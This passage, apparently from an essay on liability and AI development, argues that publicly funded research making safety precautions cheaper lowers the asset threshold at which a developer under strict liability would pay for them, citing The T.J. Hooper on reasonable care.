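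Research can still affect a company's choices by making precautions cheaper. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, a developer under strict liability needed more than $7.5 billion in assets before a $60 million precaution was worth paying for. If publicly funded researchers found a way to do the same thing for $20 million, that threshold would fall to $2.5 billion. A developer that ignored a published method would also find it harder to convince a court that it took reasonable care, much as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* did after failing to equip their tugs with cheap radios. A developer with less than $2.5 billion in assets, or one whose victims would never trace the harm to it, would still have no financial reason to spend the $20 million unless a rule required it.
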